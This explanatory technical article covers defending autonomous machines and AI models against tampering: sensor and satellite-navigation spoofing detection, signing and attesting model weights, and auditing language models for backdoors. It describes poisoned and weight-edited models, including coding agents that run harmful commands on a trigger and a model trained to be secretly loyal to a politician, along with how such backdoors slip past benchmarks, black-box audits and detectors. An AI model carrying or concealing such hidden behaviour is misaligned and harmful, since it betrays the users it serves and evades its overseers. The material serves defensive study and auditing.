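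Authentication protects a sensor's message but not the measurement in it, so a sensor that has been deceived will put a valid code on a false reading. Fang and colleagues give the example of radar, which calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return. An attacker can choose the distance the radar reports by sending the pulse back with an extra delay, without changing anything on the network. Satellite navigation receivers can also be deceived, because most civilian signals carry no authentication. Europe's Galileo system now authenticates its navigation messages, but an attacker may still be able to receive genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay.

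In dynamic watermarking, the controller adds a small, secret random disturbance to its commands and checks that the effect appears in the sensor readings. The monitor has a copy of the disturbance and includes it in its prediction, so the residual (the difference between predicted and actual readings) doesn't grow in a healthy machine. If an attacker replays old readings, they contain the effect of an old disturbance and don't match the prediction.

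In the drone example, the residual's variance in normal flight is 2² = 4. Suppose the test signal changes the drone's readings with a standard deviation of 1 metre. Under replay, the missing effect of the current signal and the leftover effect of the old one each add 1 to the variance, for a total of 6. The share of readings beyond 5.15 metres rises from 1% to 3.5%. If the standard deviation is 2 metres instead, the variance is 12 and the share is nearly 14%. A stronger signal speeds up detection but makes the drone fly worse. The average residual stays at zero under replay, so a cumulative test has to add up squared residuals, as Murguia and Ruths do.

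Dynamic watermarking has worked in realistic simulations for some years. In *Detecting Deception Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles via Linear Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking* (2020), a detailed car model drove a 1,137-metre course, and a replay attack began 50 seconds in. The test score exceeded its threshold immediately and kept exceeding it as the attack continued.

That method needed equations for how the car moves. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) extended it to a machine steered by camera, for which nobody can write such equations. In simulation, a robot arm reached for a target while avoiding a moving human arm. One neural network compressed each image into 64 numbers, and another predicted how those numbers would change, given the commands and the secret signal.

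With the signal on, the monitor detected the replay in all 30 attacked runs, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds, though in one run it had already raised a false alarm before the attack began. Without the signal, it detected none. The robot came within 3 centimetres of the person's arm in 20 of 30 attacked runs when it ignored the alarm, and in none when the alarm made it stop. However, the signal also caused false alarms in 6 of 30 clean runs, compared with none when it was off, and a factory would be unlikely to accept a robot that stops unnecessarily in a fifth of its runs.

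A secret test signal protects well against replay attacks but much less against covert and zero-dynamics attacks. A covert attacker alters live readings to subtract only the effect of the tampering, so the test signal's effect remains. A zero-dynamics attacker doesn't alter the readings. Detecting these two attacks takes an extra sensor, authenticated commands or a monitor at the machine's end.

### Tests against navigation spoofing

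In satellite-navigation spoofing, an attacker transmits counterfeit signals so that a receiver calculates a false position. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) points out that single-antenna checks of the signal itself give many false alarms in cities, where buildings reflect the signals, and that multi-antenna checks need hardware many vehicles don't have. It proposes comparing the motion implied by the satellite positions with data from the car's camera and other sensors. For example, if the satellite position moves down the road while the car is standing still at a red light, the signals may be counterfeit.

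*High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, 2026) tests a detector of this kind on recorded driving data. At each step, the detector compares how far the car moved according to the satellites with how far according to its motion sensors, and divides the difference by its expected uncertainty. It then keeps a cumulative total much like the one above. A neural network takes the current difference, its rate of change and the total as inputs, and the detector raises an alarm only after several suspicious steps in a row. The method assumes that the attacker hasn't also tampered with the motion sensors.

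Sabir and colleagues trained the detector on part of one data set, tested it on another part, and then ran it unchanged on two further recordings.

| Recording | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Attacks detected | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same data set, held-out part | 84.8% | 0.27% | All | 3.5 seconds |
| Second data set | 95.4% | 1.3% | 3 of 4 | About 5 times as long |
| Third data set | 83.0% | 12.7% | 2 of 2 | 10 times as long |

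The two rates are per sample, not per attack. The first row is a good result, and much of it is due to the cumulative total. When Sabir and colleagues removed the total, the detection rate fell to 12%, the detector missed half of the attacks, and the delay rose to 166 seconds.

The third row is closer to what an engineer should expect on an unfamiliar road. On that recording, a much simpler detector based on a Kalman filter also caught both attacks, with a shorter average delay and no false alarms. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that two attacks are too few for a statistical conclusion, so this result doesn't show that the simpler detector is better in general. The 12.7% also makes the false alarms sound more disruptive than they would be to a passenger, because the 29 false samples came in just two episodes.

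Slow spoofing is still hard to detect. In Park and Yoo's flight simulations, the autopilot's alarm missed the drift, but a purpose-built monitor of the Kalman filter's residuals caught it in 20 of 20 runs at every speed from 2 to 20 centimetres a second. At half a centimetre a second, the monitor caught only 1 run in 10. Even that drift adds up to 9 metres over a half-hour flight, enough to make an inspection drone hit a pylon. The monitor also gave a false alarm in 1 of 10 clean runs, but with so few runs, the true rate could be under 1% or over 40%.

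Tests with real radio signals are rarer. *Context-Aware Operational Security for Autonomous Drones* (2026) describes tests on a home-built drone, which faced fake GPS signals from a transmitter and three kinds of attack on its command link. An onboard neural network used the stream of commands and the drone's current flight phase to classify short stretches of flight as normal or as one of the four kinds of attack. It was right 98.1% of the time, with an estimated delay of about a quarter of a second. On the smaller of two onboard computers, it used three and a half of the four processor cores and raised power use from 2.75 to about 5 watts.

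The accuracy figure is less informative than it looks, because the study gives no false alarm rate. A poorly trained version of the same network still reached 80.8% accuracy, and its other scores match those it would get by labelling every stretch of flight the same way. At ten decisions a second, a false alarm rate of 2% would produce twelve false alarms a minute, while a rate of 0.01% would produce about four an hour.

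A false signal sometimes carries a physical trace that the attacker can't remove. The GNSS-WASP attack uses a separate transmitter for each satellite, a few kilometres away, to shift a whole group of drones while nearly preserving its formation. In *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax*, Park and Yoo (2026) propose detecting the attack by the curvature of its signals. A real satellite is about 20,000 kilometres away, so its signal arrives as an almost flat wave. The wave from a nearby transmitter is curved, so it travels an extra distance of about q²/2d to reach a drone at distance q from the centre of the group, where d is the distance to the transmitter. For a drone 45 metres from the centre and a transmitter 5 kilometres away, the extra distance is about 20 centimetres. The attacker can't remove the curvature by delaying the signal, because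 the delay is the same for every drone.

In simulations with 16 drones, this test detected the attack in 13% to 60% of ten-second windows in straight flight, depending on the conditions. The countermeasure proposed along with GNSS-WASP detected it in at most 5%. When the drones turned in formation and had receivers that measured speed precisely, the test detected the attack in every window. The test needs no extra antennas, but the drones must measure the distances between them and share their raw satellite data. An attacker can still avoid detection by moving the transmitters further away, and the distance needed grows with the square of the group's width.

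## Checking that the model running is the model approved

Trustworthy sensor readings don't help much if someone has swapped the model that interprets them. Suppose engineers test and approve a new defect-recognition model for the inspection drone. The model file then passes through a model repository, an update server and the drone's disk before it is loaded into memory, where it stays for the whole flight. Someone could change it at any of these points.

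Engineers can guard against this with six checks, listed here in the order they happen. Each one requires trust in somebody or something.

| Check | What it shows if it passes | Whom or what one must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Record of origins | Which data, starting model and training process the developer says went into the model | The developer who wrote the record |
| Hash of the weights | The file is the same, bit for bit, as the one the engineers approved | Whoever supplied the approved hash |
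| Signature | The holder of a certain key vouched for that hash | The key's holder, and whoever confirms whose key it is |
| Verification at loading | The file on the disk still matches just before use | The program that does the checking |
| Hardware attestation | The chip really loaded that program and those weights | The chip's manufacturer |
| Recheck during operation | The weights in memory still match | The checking program and its stored copy of the hash |

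### From the training data to the drone

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends that developers publish signed claims about how they made a model, including the process and data they used. A dishonest developer can lie in such a record, but if a data source later turns out to be poisoned, honest records show which models used it. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* suggests keeping a dataset's hash in its record of origins, so that anyone can check whether the data has changed since.

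A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing one of a model's billions of weights produces a completely different number, and no one knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

A model usually consists of several files. These may include a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into the fragments a language model works with, as well as the weights. Changing the tokenizer can change the model's behaviour without changing the weights' hash. If the developer signs each file separately, a user can also end up with this month's weights and last month's configuration, both with valid signatures. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format that avoids this by putting the hashes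 of all the files in one list and signing the list.

An intruder who can replace a model on a website can usually replace the hash published next to it, so the hash needs a signature. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Users then don't have to trust the website, because any change to the model would invalidate the signature.

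The user still has to know whose key it is. A company may vouch for its own keys with certificates, or a signing service may tie the signature to an ordinary login, but then the user must also trust the login system.

CoSAI advises developers to sign a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter the model between training and publication. CoSAI also advises users to verify the signature right after downloading the files, and ideally again just before loading them into memory.

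A hash is no use if nobody recomputes it. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that in September 2026 security researchers disclosed a flaw in four major coding agents, including Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. The agents requested the version of a plug-in with an approved hash but never checked that the code they received matched that hash.

An intruder who controls the drone's operating system could make the checking program report success whatever the file contains. Hardware attestation addresses this by using a protected area of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, that even the operating system can't alter. As software and weights load into this area, the chip hashes them and signs the result with a key that only the chip holds. A remote verifier compares this hash with the approved one. The verifier also sends a fresh random number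 for the chip to include in its answer, so an intruder can't replay an old answer.

Attestation covers only what the chip has measured, and protected areas are often too small or too slow for a large model. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small image model entirely inside a protected area. Training took 211 seconds, compared with 7 on ordinary hardware.

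### What a valid signature can't show

A valid signature shows that the model file hasn't changed since someone signed it. If the model already contained a backdoor then, the signature will still be valid.

Banerjee and Aarne imagine a foreign intelligence service that plants poisoned code in public repositories. An AI company trains its coding agent on the code, and nine months pass before anyone notices that the agent has been writing exploitable bugs into American software. Even if the company had hashed its data, signed its model and verified it on every machine, all the checks would have passed. They would also have passed with the 250 poisoned documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, if the documents were already in the dataset when the developer hashed it.

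Attackers can also obtain genuine signatures. In June 2026, a self-spreading program called Miasma poisoned 32 software packages published under a Red Hat name. According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, the attackers had hijacked the credentials an automated system used for publishing, so the malicious packages came with signed statements of integrity.

Sometimes the model's publisher is the attacker. Many people download checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) that strangers have fine-tuned. A signature on such a checkpoint shows only who published it. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of coding agents, warns that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can let an attacker run commands on the user's machine (remote code execution).

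Three of the same researchers worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which altered two open-weight coding models so that a trigger in the material an agent was reading would make it issue a harmful command. The attack worked in up to 96.2% of trials. The commands could steal data, modify files or destroy the user's work, depending on what the agent had permission to do.

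Benchmark scores won't reveal such a model, because the backdoor stays inactive on ordinary tasks. Syros and colleagues found that their altered models could match or beat the clean ones on standard benchmarks, which would give users a reason to prefer the altered models. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues found that altered small models stayed within 1.7 percentage points of their original capabilities. A difference that small would be hard to detect with a benchmark, since the margin of error for a model that gets 80% on 1,000 questions is about 2.5 points either way.

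Testing in the wrong harness can also miss the backdoor, as Matsuoka warned. One of the altered models issued the harmful command in 95% of triggered trials when it ran in the attacker's chosen harness with a particular tool available. It never issued the command when the researchers removed that tool or used a different harness, even with the trigger present.

Syros and colleagues note that there is no established procedure for certifying that a downloaded checkpoint is free of backdoors. They recommend checking where a model came from, screening its behaviour in the harness where it will run, and running the agent in an isolated environment with as few permissions as possible. Another option is to search the weights for planted behaviour, but Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes this as inherently challenging.

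Checks on the model also miss attacks on the software around it. In November 2026, *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that two releases of a Microsoft package for building agents contained code that stole cloud and code-hosting credentials as soon as Python started. A team could have run those releases with genuine model weights, so the list of approved hashes has to include the harness and its plug-ins.

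### Weights that change in memory

A model's weights can change in memory even after its file passes every check at loading. Radiation or a failing memory chip can flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. An attacker can also flip bits by disturbing neighbouring memory cells, or overwrite the weights with software that has access to the memory.

The damage depends on which bit flips. Many models store each weight in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. If a weight is 0.5, flipping its lowest bit changes it to about 0.504, which will rarely matter. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, and a number that large can make everything else the layer calculates negligible.

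The first defence is error-correcting memory, which stores a few extra bits with each group of data bits, typically enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. It doesn't help if malicious software overwrites a weight, because the memory then stores extra bits that match the new value.

A program can catch those changes by rehashing the weights while the system runs. Suppose the drone's recognition model has 100 million weights of two bytes each, or 200 megabytes. A background task that reads 10 megabytes a second takes 20 seconds to read them all, so a changed weight could go unnoticed for up to 20 seconds. In that time, a drone flying at 5 metres a second covers 100 metres and may pass a pylon. Reading faster shortens the delay but leaves less memory bandwidth for the model. The check also misses any change that an attacker reverses before the task next reads the affected weights.

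Hashing the weights in pieces can show where a change happened. Jin and colleagues, whose aim was speed, split each block of numbers into chunks, hash the chunks in parallel on the graphics processor, and then hash the list of results. If the drone's model has 200 chunks of one megabyte and only chunk 83 fails, the system can reload that chunk from the signed file. It should save the damaged chunk first so that an investigator can tell whether one bit changed or ten thousand weights did.

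A simple checksum is faster than a cryptographic hash and good enough for detecting accidental changes. A 32-bit checksum misses a random change about once in 4 billion cases. But an attacker who controls what is written can choose changes that leave the checksum the same, so detecting deliberate changes requires a cryptographic hash.

Hashing can't detect a processor that has the right weights and multiplies them wrongly. Engineers catch this by checking the calculation itself. Much of a neural network's work consists of multiplying a table of weights W by a column of inputs x to get outputs y = Wx. When the engineers approve the model, they add up each column of W and store the sums as a row c. At run time, the outputs must satisfy

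y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ = c x

For example, if a layer's rows of weights are (2, 1) and (0, 3), its column sums are c = (2, 4). For the inputs 1 and 2, the outputs are 4 and 6, which add up to 10, and c x is also 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10. If a bit flip turns the 3 into a 7, the second output becomes 14, so the outputs add up to 18 instead of 10 and the check fails.

This check takes little extra computation, because it adds the equivalent of one row to a table that may have thousands. It has to allow for rounding, so it misses very small changes. It also misses an attack that adds 4 to one weight and subtracts 4 from another in the same column, because the column sum stays the same.

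Running the whole calculation again is more thorough. A second run on the same processor can catch a momentary error, but if the weights in memory have changed, both runs will give the same wrong answer. The second run therefore needs its own copy of the weights and preferably its own processor, which roughly doubles the computing resources needed.

### When the model runs on someone else's computers

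Many customers never have the weights, so they can't hash the model. They send data to a provider, which fine-tunes a model for them and answers their requests over the internet. The provider, or someone who has broken into its systems, could skip some of the training, add a backdoor, or answer requests with a cheaper model.

Sharif suggests in an Internet-Draft, which is not an adopted internet standard, that providers sign every output together with a record of the model's origin. A customer could then prove later which provider sent an answer, but the signature alone doesn't show that the provider ran the model it named.

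Some tests need little computation and catch particular kinds of cheating. Jin and colleagues describe one in which the customer hides a marker in the training data and later checks whether the model has learned it. This test catches a provider that did no fine-tuning but not one that did half of it. A zero-knowledge proof takes far more computation, but it can show mathematically that the provider did a calculation correctly, without revealing the weights. For a model with 13 billion weights, the proof can add up to 15 minutes to the time needed to produce a single token.

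Jin and colleagues propose spot checks instead. Their system, AFTune, divides a training run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few training steps. It works like this:

1. The provider publishes the hash of the base model, and the customer hashes the training data.
2. During training, the provider saves the numbers that pass between blocks and sends the customer their hashes.
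3. When training is over, the customer picks some blocks to check. The provider can't predict which, and can no longer change the hashes.
4. A trusted execution environment on the provider's side repeats the calculation for those blocks. It compares the saved numbers with the hashes, and the new results with the saved ones.
5. The customer receives the verdict but never sees the weights.

Each block fits in the protected area even when the whole model doesn't. The main training run stays on ordinary hardware.

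The researchers measured the overhead on two language models, training each on 2,048 examples. For Qwen3-14B, keeping the records raised training time from 115 seconds to between 128 and 147 seconds, an increase of 11% to 28% depending on block size. For Llama-3.1-8B, the increase was 18% to 36%. The saved numbers took up 131 to 304 gigabytes, which is a lot for such short runs. Checking is also slow, since a single medium-sized Llama block took 48 seconds to check, while the entire training run without records took 63. However, several machines can check blocks at the same time, and they don't need graphics processors.

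If the customer checks a share π of the blocks at random and the provider has tampered with k of them, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

P = 1 − (1 − π)ᵏ

Jin and colleagues calculated the chances of catching several kinds of cheating on the Llama model. Checking 10% of the blocks gives a 90% chance of catching a provider that tampered with 22 of them, but only a 10% chance if it tampered with one.

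| What the provider did | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped a quarter of the training steps | 5%, at random | 87.3% |
| Replaced a tenth of the training data with poisoned data | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
| The same | 10%, all where data enters the model | 97.8% |
| Swapped every layer of the model at one step | 20%, at random | 87.3% |
| Altered a tenth of the weights at one step | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

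Checks for poisoned data work much better when they are aimed at the blocks that take in training data. The Llama model has 32 layers, so with four layers to a block, only one block in eight takes in training data, and checking a tenth of all blocks can cover most of those. A small change to the weights could be in any block, so a customer who is seriously worried about backdoors may have to check them all. Doing so is certain to detect any change larger than rounding error.

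False alarms should be rare. If a provider substitutes other data, the hashes won't match, and rounding can't cause such a mismatch. Only altered weights require someone to judge how large a difference is suspicious, and in the tests successful backdoors changed the weights far more than rounding did.

The same method can check individual answers after training. The provider records the numbers that pass between groups of layers for each request, and the protected hardware repeats part of the calculation. Rounding is a bigger problem here because, in bfloat16, two machines running the same model can differ by as much as an attacker would need to change the answer. The attacker would have to work out the change while the customer waits for a reply, which is hard, but Jin and colleagues don't regard that as a guarantee. They recommend at least float32, a 32-bit format that cuts the rounding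 differences by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. It takes twice as much memory per number, so a provider that normally runs its models in 16 bits would have to pay for the extra precision.

A customer who checks every block can confirm that the provider used the agreed starting model, data and settings, as long as the protected hardware is sound. The training will still pass the audit if the base model already had a backdoor when the provider published its hash, or if the customer's own data was poisoned, because the provider still trained as agreed.

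## Searching a trained model for hidden behaviour

A model that had a backdoor from the start can still pass every hash and signature check. To find the backdoor, an auditor has to examine the model itself, and the available methods depend on how much access the auditor has. A customer of an online service can only send inputs and read the outputs. Someone who has downloaded the model can also inspect its weights and its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it runs. An auditor who also has a trusted earlier version can see which weights changed.

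### Testing and questioning

The simplest search is to run the model on many inputs and look for bad behaviour. This reveals a backdoor only if one of the inputs contains the trigger. Suppose the inspection drone's defect-recognition model overlooks cracks whenever a certain marking is in view, and one picture in a million contains something like that marking. Ten thousand test pictures then have about a 1% chance of including the trigger. If the attacker invented the marking and it appears in no picture available to the auditor, testing more pictures will not reveal the backdoor.

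An auditor can also ask a language model about hidden aims. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tried this on a target with no fixed trigger phrase. They trained Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to be secretly loyal to one politician. When a user held extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met this condition, at every model size. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations that did not meet the condition, and in at most 1% where the politician was someone else.

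The audit used five techniques:

- asking the model directly about its loyalties
- writing the first words of its answer for it
- writing the first words of a hidden scratchpad in which it plans its answer
- dropping the chat format, so that the model simply continues a text
- letting the model write both sides of a conversation

Each technique produced 30 answers per model at each of several levels of the auditor's prior knowledge. Prompts that didn't draw on the politician's identity had a 0% detection rate for every technique and model size, even when they used the condition that activates the loyalty. When the auditor knew who the politician was, the best detection rate was 17% (5 of 30 answers), from direct questions to the 7-billion-parameter model. The original models, without the added training, produced no false alarms.

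Thirty answers is a small sample, and a technique that works a tenth of the time would still fail on all thirty in about 4% of such trials. But 45 separate trials produced no successes, which is hard to attribute to luck.

Petri, a program that searches for bad behaviour by holding whole conversations with a model, did little better until it was given both the politician and the condition. Then the loyal behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three models. But it also seemed to appear in 70% of conversations with the smallest *untrained* model, because extreme prompts can draw such answers from a model with no loyalty. An auditor therefore has to compare results for different politicians. In one such comparison on the 7-billion-parameter model, the politician it was loyal to scored 18% and four substitutes scored 4% to 8%.

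Doing this without a lead would take 200,000 conversations if the auditor had 200 plausible politicians and 50 plausible conditions to test, and ran 20 conversations for each combination.

Access to the training data helps more. Lamerton and Roger had another language model rate 100 random training conversations from 1 to 5 for how worrying they looked. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, 5 of the 7 top-rated conversations were poisoned. When 3.125% was poisoned, 1 of the 3 top-rated conversations was. Finding one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation, though Lamerton and Roger warn that more sophisticated poisoned data might look harmless.

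### Checking an explanation against the input

Some models that sort text into categories also give a short reason for each decision. A backdoor that forces the wrong category may leave the model with a reason that has little to do with the text. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, turned this into a test that needs only queries:

1. The auditor runs 256 clean examples through the model and collects a category and a short summary for each.
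2. A program calculates a drift score, D = 1 − max(G₁, G₂). G₁ is the share of the summary's content words that also occur in the input. G₂ measures how similar the summary is to the closest clause of the input, with rarer words counting for more.
3. For each category, the auditor sets a threshold that about 5% of the clean examples exceed.
4. The auditor flags a new input if its score is above the threshold for the category the model chose.

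For example, a maintenance note might read "Insulator on pylon 14 has a crack". If the model answers "urgent" and summarises the note as "insulator crack", both words of the summary are in the note and D is 0. If it answers "no action" with the summary "routine visit, everything normal", none of the summary's words are in the note, G₁ is 0, G₂ is close to 0, and D is close to 1.

Liu and Zou tested two 7-billion-parameter models on five data sets with four kinds of attack, 40 combinations in all. The false alarm rate never exceeded 3.7%. In 39 combinations, fewer than 10% of triggered inputs both got the attacker's category and passed the check. The exception was one attack on a Qwen model that sorted news stories by topic, where half of the triggered inputs did both. The same attack on a Mistral model succeeded only 1% of the time, so the weakness may lie in how that particular Qwen model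 words its reasons.

The method assumes that the attacker tampered with the categories but not the explanations. When Liu and Zou trained models to give plausible explanations too, the drift score separated triggered from clean inputs about as well as chance. A more elaborate check, which asks the model again about only the evidence it quoted, did better but still missed 46% to 63% of the attacks at a 10% false alarm rate.

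Because the test checks one input at a time, it may detect an attack as it happens, but it can't show that a model has no hidden behaviour before anyone has used the trigger.

### Reconstructing the trigger

An auditor who has the model's weights can search for a trigger instead of waiting for it to turn up. One family of methods works backwards from a suspected output. It starts with a random string, uses the weights to calculate which change to the string would make that output more likely, makes the change and repeats. If a very short string forces the output, the model is suspect. These methods assume that the trigger is short and fixed and that the auditor can guess the output. Guessing is practical for a model that sorts notes into five categories, but a software agent's harmful output could be any command.

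In February 2026, Microsoft released a scanner for open-weight language models that relies on their tendency to memorise some of their training text. The scanner has the model generate text freely and searches the output for fragments of poisoned examples. It then works out the trigger from those fragments and from their effect on the model's output and attention (the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word counts). The method depends on the model having memorised the poisoned text well enough to reproduce it.

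That assumption failed in one retest. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responded to users who were obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model wrote freely, only one related to the backdoor, and that was an ordinary question about a book title, which wouldn't have activated it. The retest covered only the free-writing stage, and the trigger was a way of talking. A phrase repeated word for word in every poisoned example should be easier to recover.

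The same study scored the 512 texts with its own method, which compares the suspect model's activations with those of a second model trained to imitate it on harmless prompts. The Harry Potter question ranked second, behind the string "13427", so a person would still have to separate real clues from irrelevant texts.

A search may also recover a trigger that the attacker did not plant. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could set off the same harmful responses. This makes detection easier, since any working trigger proves that something is wrong. But blocking the recovered phrase may leave other working triggers, and the phrase may be poor evidence of who planted the backdoor.

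### Reading the activations

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. In its most common form it calculates

s = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations at one layer, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. A positive s means "triggered". With w = (2, −1) and b = −4, activations of (5, 1) give 10 − 1 − 4 = 5, which is positive, and activations of (1, 2) give −4. A real h has thousands of entries, but the calculation is the same. Engineers choose w and b by training the probe on examples of both kinds, on the assumption that the trigger shifts the activations in a consistent direction.

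Where such examples exist, the results can be very good. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters in which a trigger phrase made the model continue English text in French or German. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into a small number of active features. Some features separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control the behaviour, so switching off a feature that detects the trigger may not disable the backdoor.

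The catch is that an auditor of an unfamiliar model has no triggered examples to train on. *Watch the Weights* (2025) gets around this by using the model's trusted base version. The method subtracts the base weights from the finetuned weights, layer by layer, and breaks the difference ΔW into simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part describes one effect of the finetuning. When a layer's input points in direction v, its output moves in direction u, and σ is the size of the effect. The largest parts tend to correspond to newly learned behaviours, so the monitor raises an alarm when activations line up unusually well with one of them. For backdoors that disable a model's safety rules, the monitor stopped up to 100% of attacks with a false alarm rate below 1.2%. The auditor needs the base model to use this method.

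### Examining the weights

A backdoor is present in the weights whether or not anyone uses the trigger, so an auditor could in principle find it without running the model.

*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, tested this on tampering that changed fewer than ten neurons in the last feed-forward layer. Someone with access to the weights had made the edits so that an AI agent would issue a harmful command when it met the trigger. The test set had 114 edited models, all variants of three base models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, and 103 untouched public models.

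The researchers first gave each model, one at a time, to two AI auditors. The auditors could inspect the weights and run the model for up to two hours, but had no original to compare it with and no hint about the trigger.

| Auditor | Models | Judged edited | Judged clean | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
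| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Both agents had a false alarm rate of 2% or less. GPT-6 Astra detected more of the edited models, 73% against 56%. It never passed an edited model as clean, but only because it didn't pass any model as clean. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes the threat as detectable by frontier agents, which is true of most of the edited models but far from all.

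Zeng and colleagues then used the auditors' observations and their own knowledge of the edits to build a detector that needs fewer resources. Each neuron in the layer has two sets of weights that determine how active it becomes and a third that determines what it adds to the output. The detector looks for a neuron whose weights are unusually large or small in all three sets. It also measures how strongly the neuron with the largest output weights favours one token. A simple formula combines five such measurements into a probability.

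On 66 models held back for testing, the detector caught 32 of 35 edited ones (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). With so few models, the true false alarm rate could be from 2% to 26%. At 9.7%, screening 10,000 clean models would flag about 970 of them. The edited test models came from the same family as the ones the detector was trained on, and Zeng and colleagues say that other kinds of edit still need testing.

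A backdoor is much easier to find when the original weights are available for comparison. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that normal finetuning changes many weights a little, while directly editing the weights to insert a backdoor changes a few groups of them a lot. But a backdoor can also be introduced through the finetuning itself, and then its traces are mixed with thousands of legitimate changes.

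*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) studied that case. In an earlier pilot, Bulut gave a leading language model the weights of finetuned versions of Gemma 3 270M, a 270-million-parameter model, along with tools to analyse them. When the language model compared one backdoored version with one clean version, it identified the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. Guessing would get all 17 right once in 131,072 attempts. But it flagged only 2 of 17 backdoored versions, and none of 21 clean ones, when it examined them one at a time.

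Judging a single model is different from picking the backdoored one out of a pair. With a pair, the auditor knows that one model has a backdoor and only has to say which looks more suspicious. Finetuning leaves many odd-looking changes in both, and the auditor can compare the two to see which changes are ordinary. But a buyer nearly always has only one model, so the auditor has to know how odd a clean model can look and then decide whether this one is odder. In the pilot, the language model often found the changed output but didn't call it a backdoor, because it hadn't found the trigger.

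Bulut's main experiment gave the auditor some of that missing comparison. A script subtracts the base weights from the finetuned ones, calculates which tokens the change affects most, and checks how often the same effect appears in clean models that the auditor has finetuned. It produces a single page with 80 rows, which GPT-6 Astra reads together with a short description of what the finetuning was supposed to do.

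The main backdoor made the model write code that sent web requests to an address ending in "invalid" instead of "test". A row on one such model's page showed that finetuning had made "invalid" more likely where the model was about to write "test". The row also showed that this had happened in none of 22 clean models.

| Hidden change | Models flagged |
|---|---|
| None (clean finetuning) | 7 of 320 |
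| Requests go to an address ending in "invalid" | 40 of 47 |
| Requests go to a destination not used in designing the page | 14 of 16 |
| Requests go to a look-alike address | 11 of 16 |
| The code sends an extra request | 6 of 15 |
| Two harmful changes that another language model proposed | 2 of 16 |
| One character of the address changes | 0 of 12 |

For the backdoor that Bulut designed the page to show, the detection rate was 85% and the false alarm rate was 2.2%. When Bulut removed the rows that showed the changed address, GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 47, so its verdicts depended on that evidence. The detection rate fell sharply for changes the page wasn't designed to show. It was also lower when poisoned examples made up a smaller share of the finetuning data, with 11 of 16 flagged at 4%, the lowest share tested. In a small trial on a model with 1 billion parameters, the detection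 rate was 9 of 9, with no false alarms in 27.

The page accounts for most of this result, since a short script that looked for new words in web addresses also found 40 of the 47 backdoored models, although it flagged 26 clean models instead of 7. Running the models worked better. Bulut ran the base model and the finetuned one on six ordinary tasks and listed the tokens that had become at least twice as likely after finetuning. With that list, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 1 of 160 clean ones. None of the tasks contained the trigger, but the backdoor had made the wrong address slightly more likely even without it.

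The difference was greatest for LoRA adapters, small add-ons that developers often train instead of changing the whole model. GPT-6 Astra flagged 0 of 48 backdoored adapters from the weights and 41 of 48 from the comparison of outputs. None of these tests included an attacker who knew about the method.

### How much a clean result is worth

A clean result is reassuring only to the extent that backdoored models rarely get one. The experiments by Zeng and colleagues and by Bulut provide enough data to calculate how often that happens.

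| Search that found nothing | Backdoored models with this result | Clean models with this result | How many times as common among clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of weight changes, backdoor of the expected kind | 15% | 98% | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 judged the model clean | 41% | 93% | 2.3 |
| Summary of weight changes, harmful changes proposed by another model | 88% | 98% | 1.1 |
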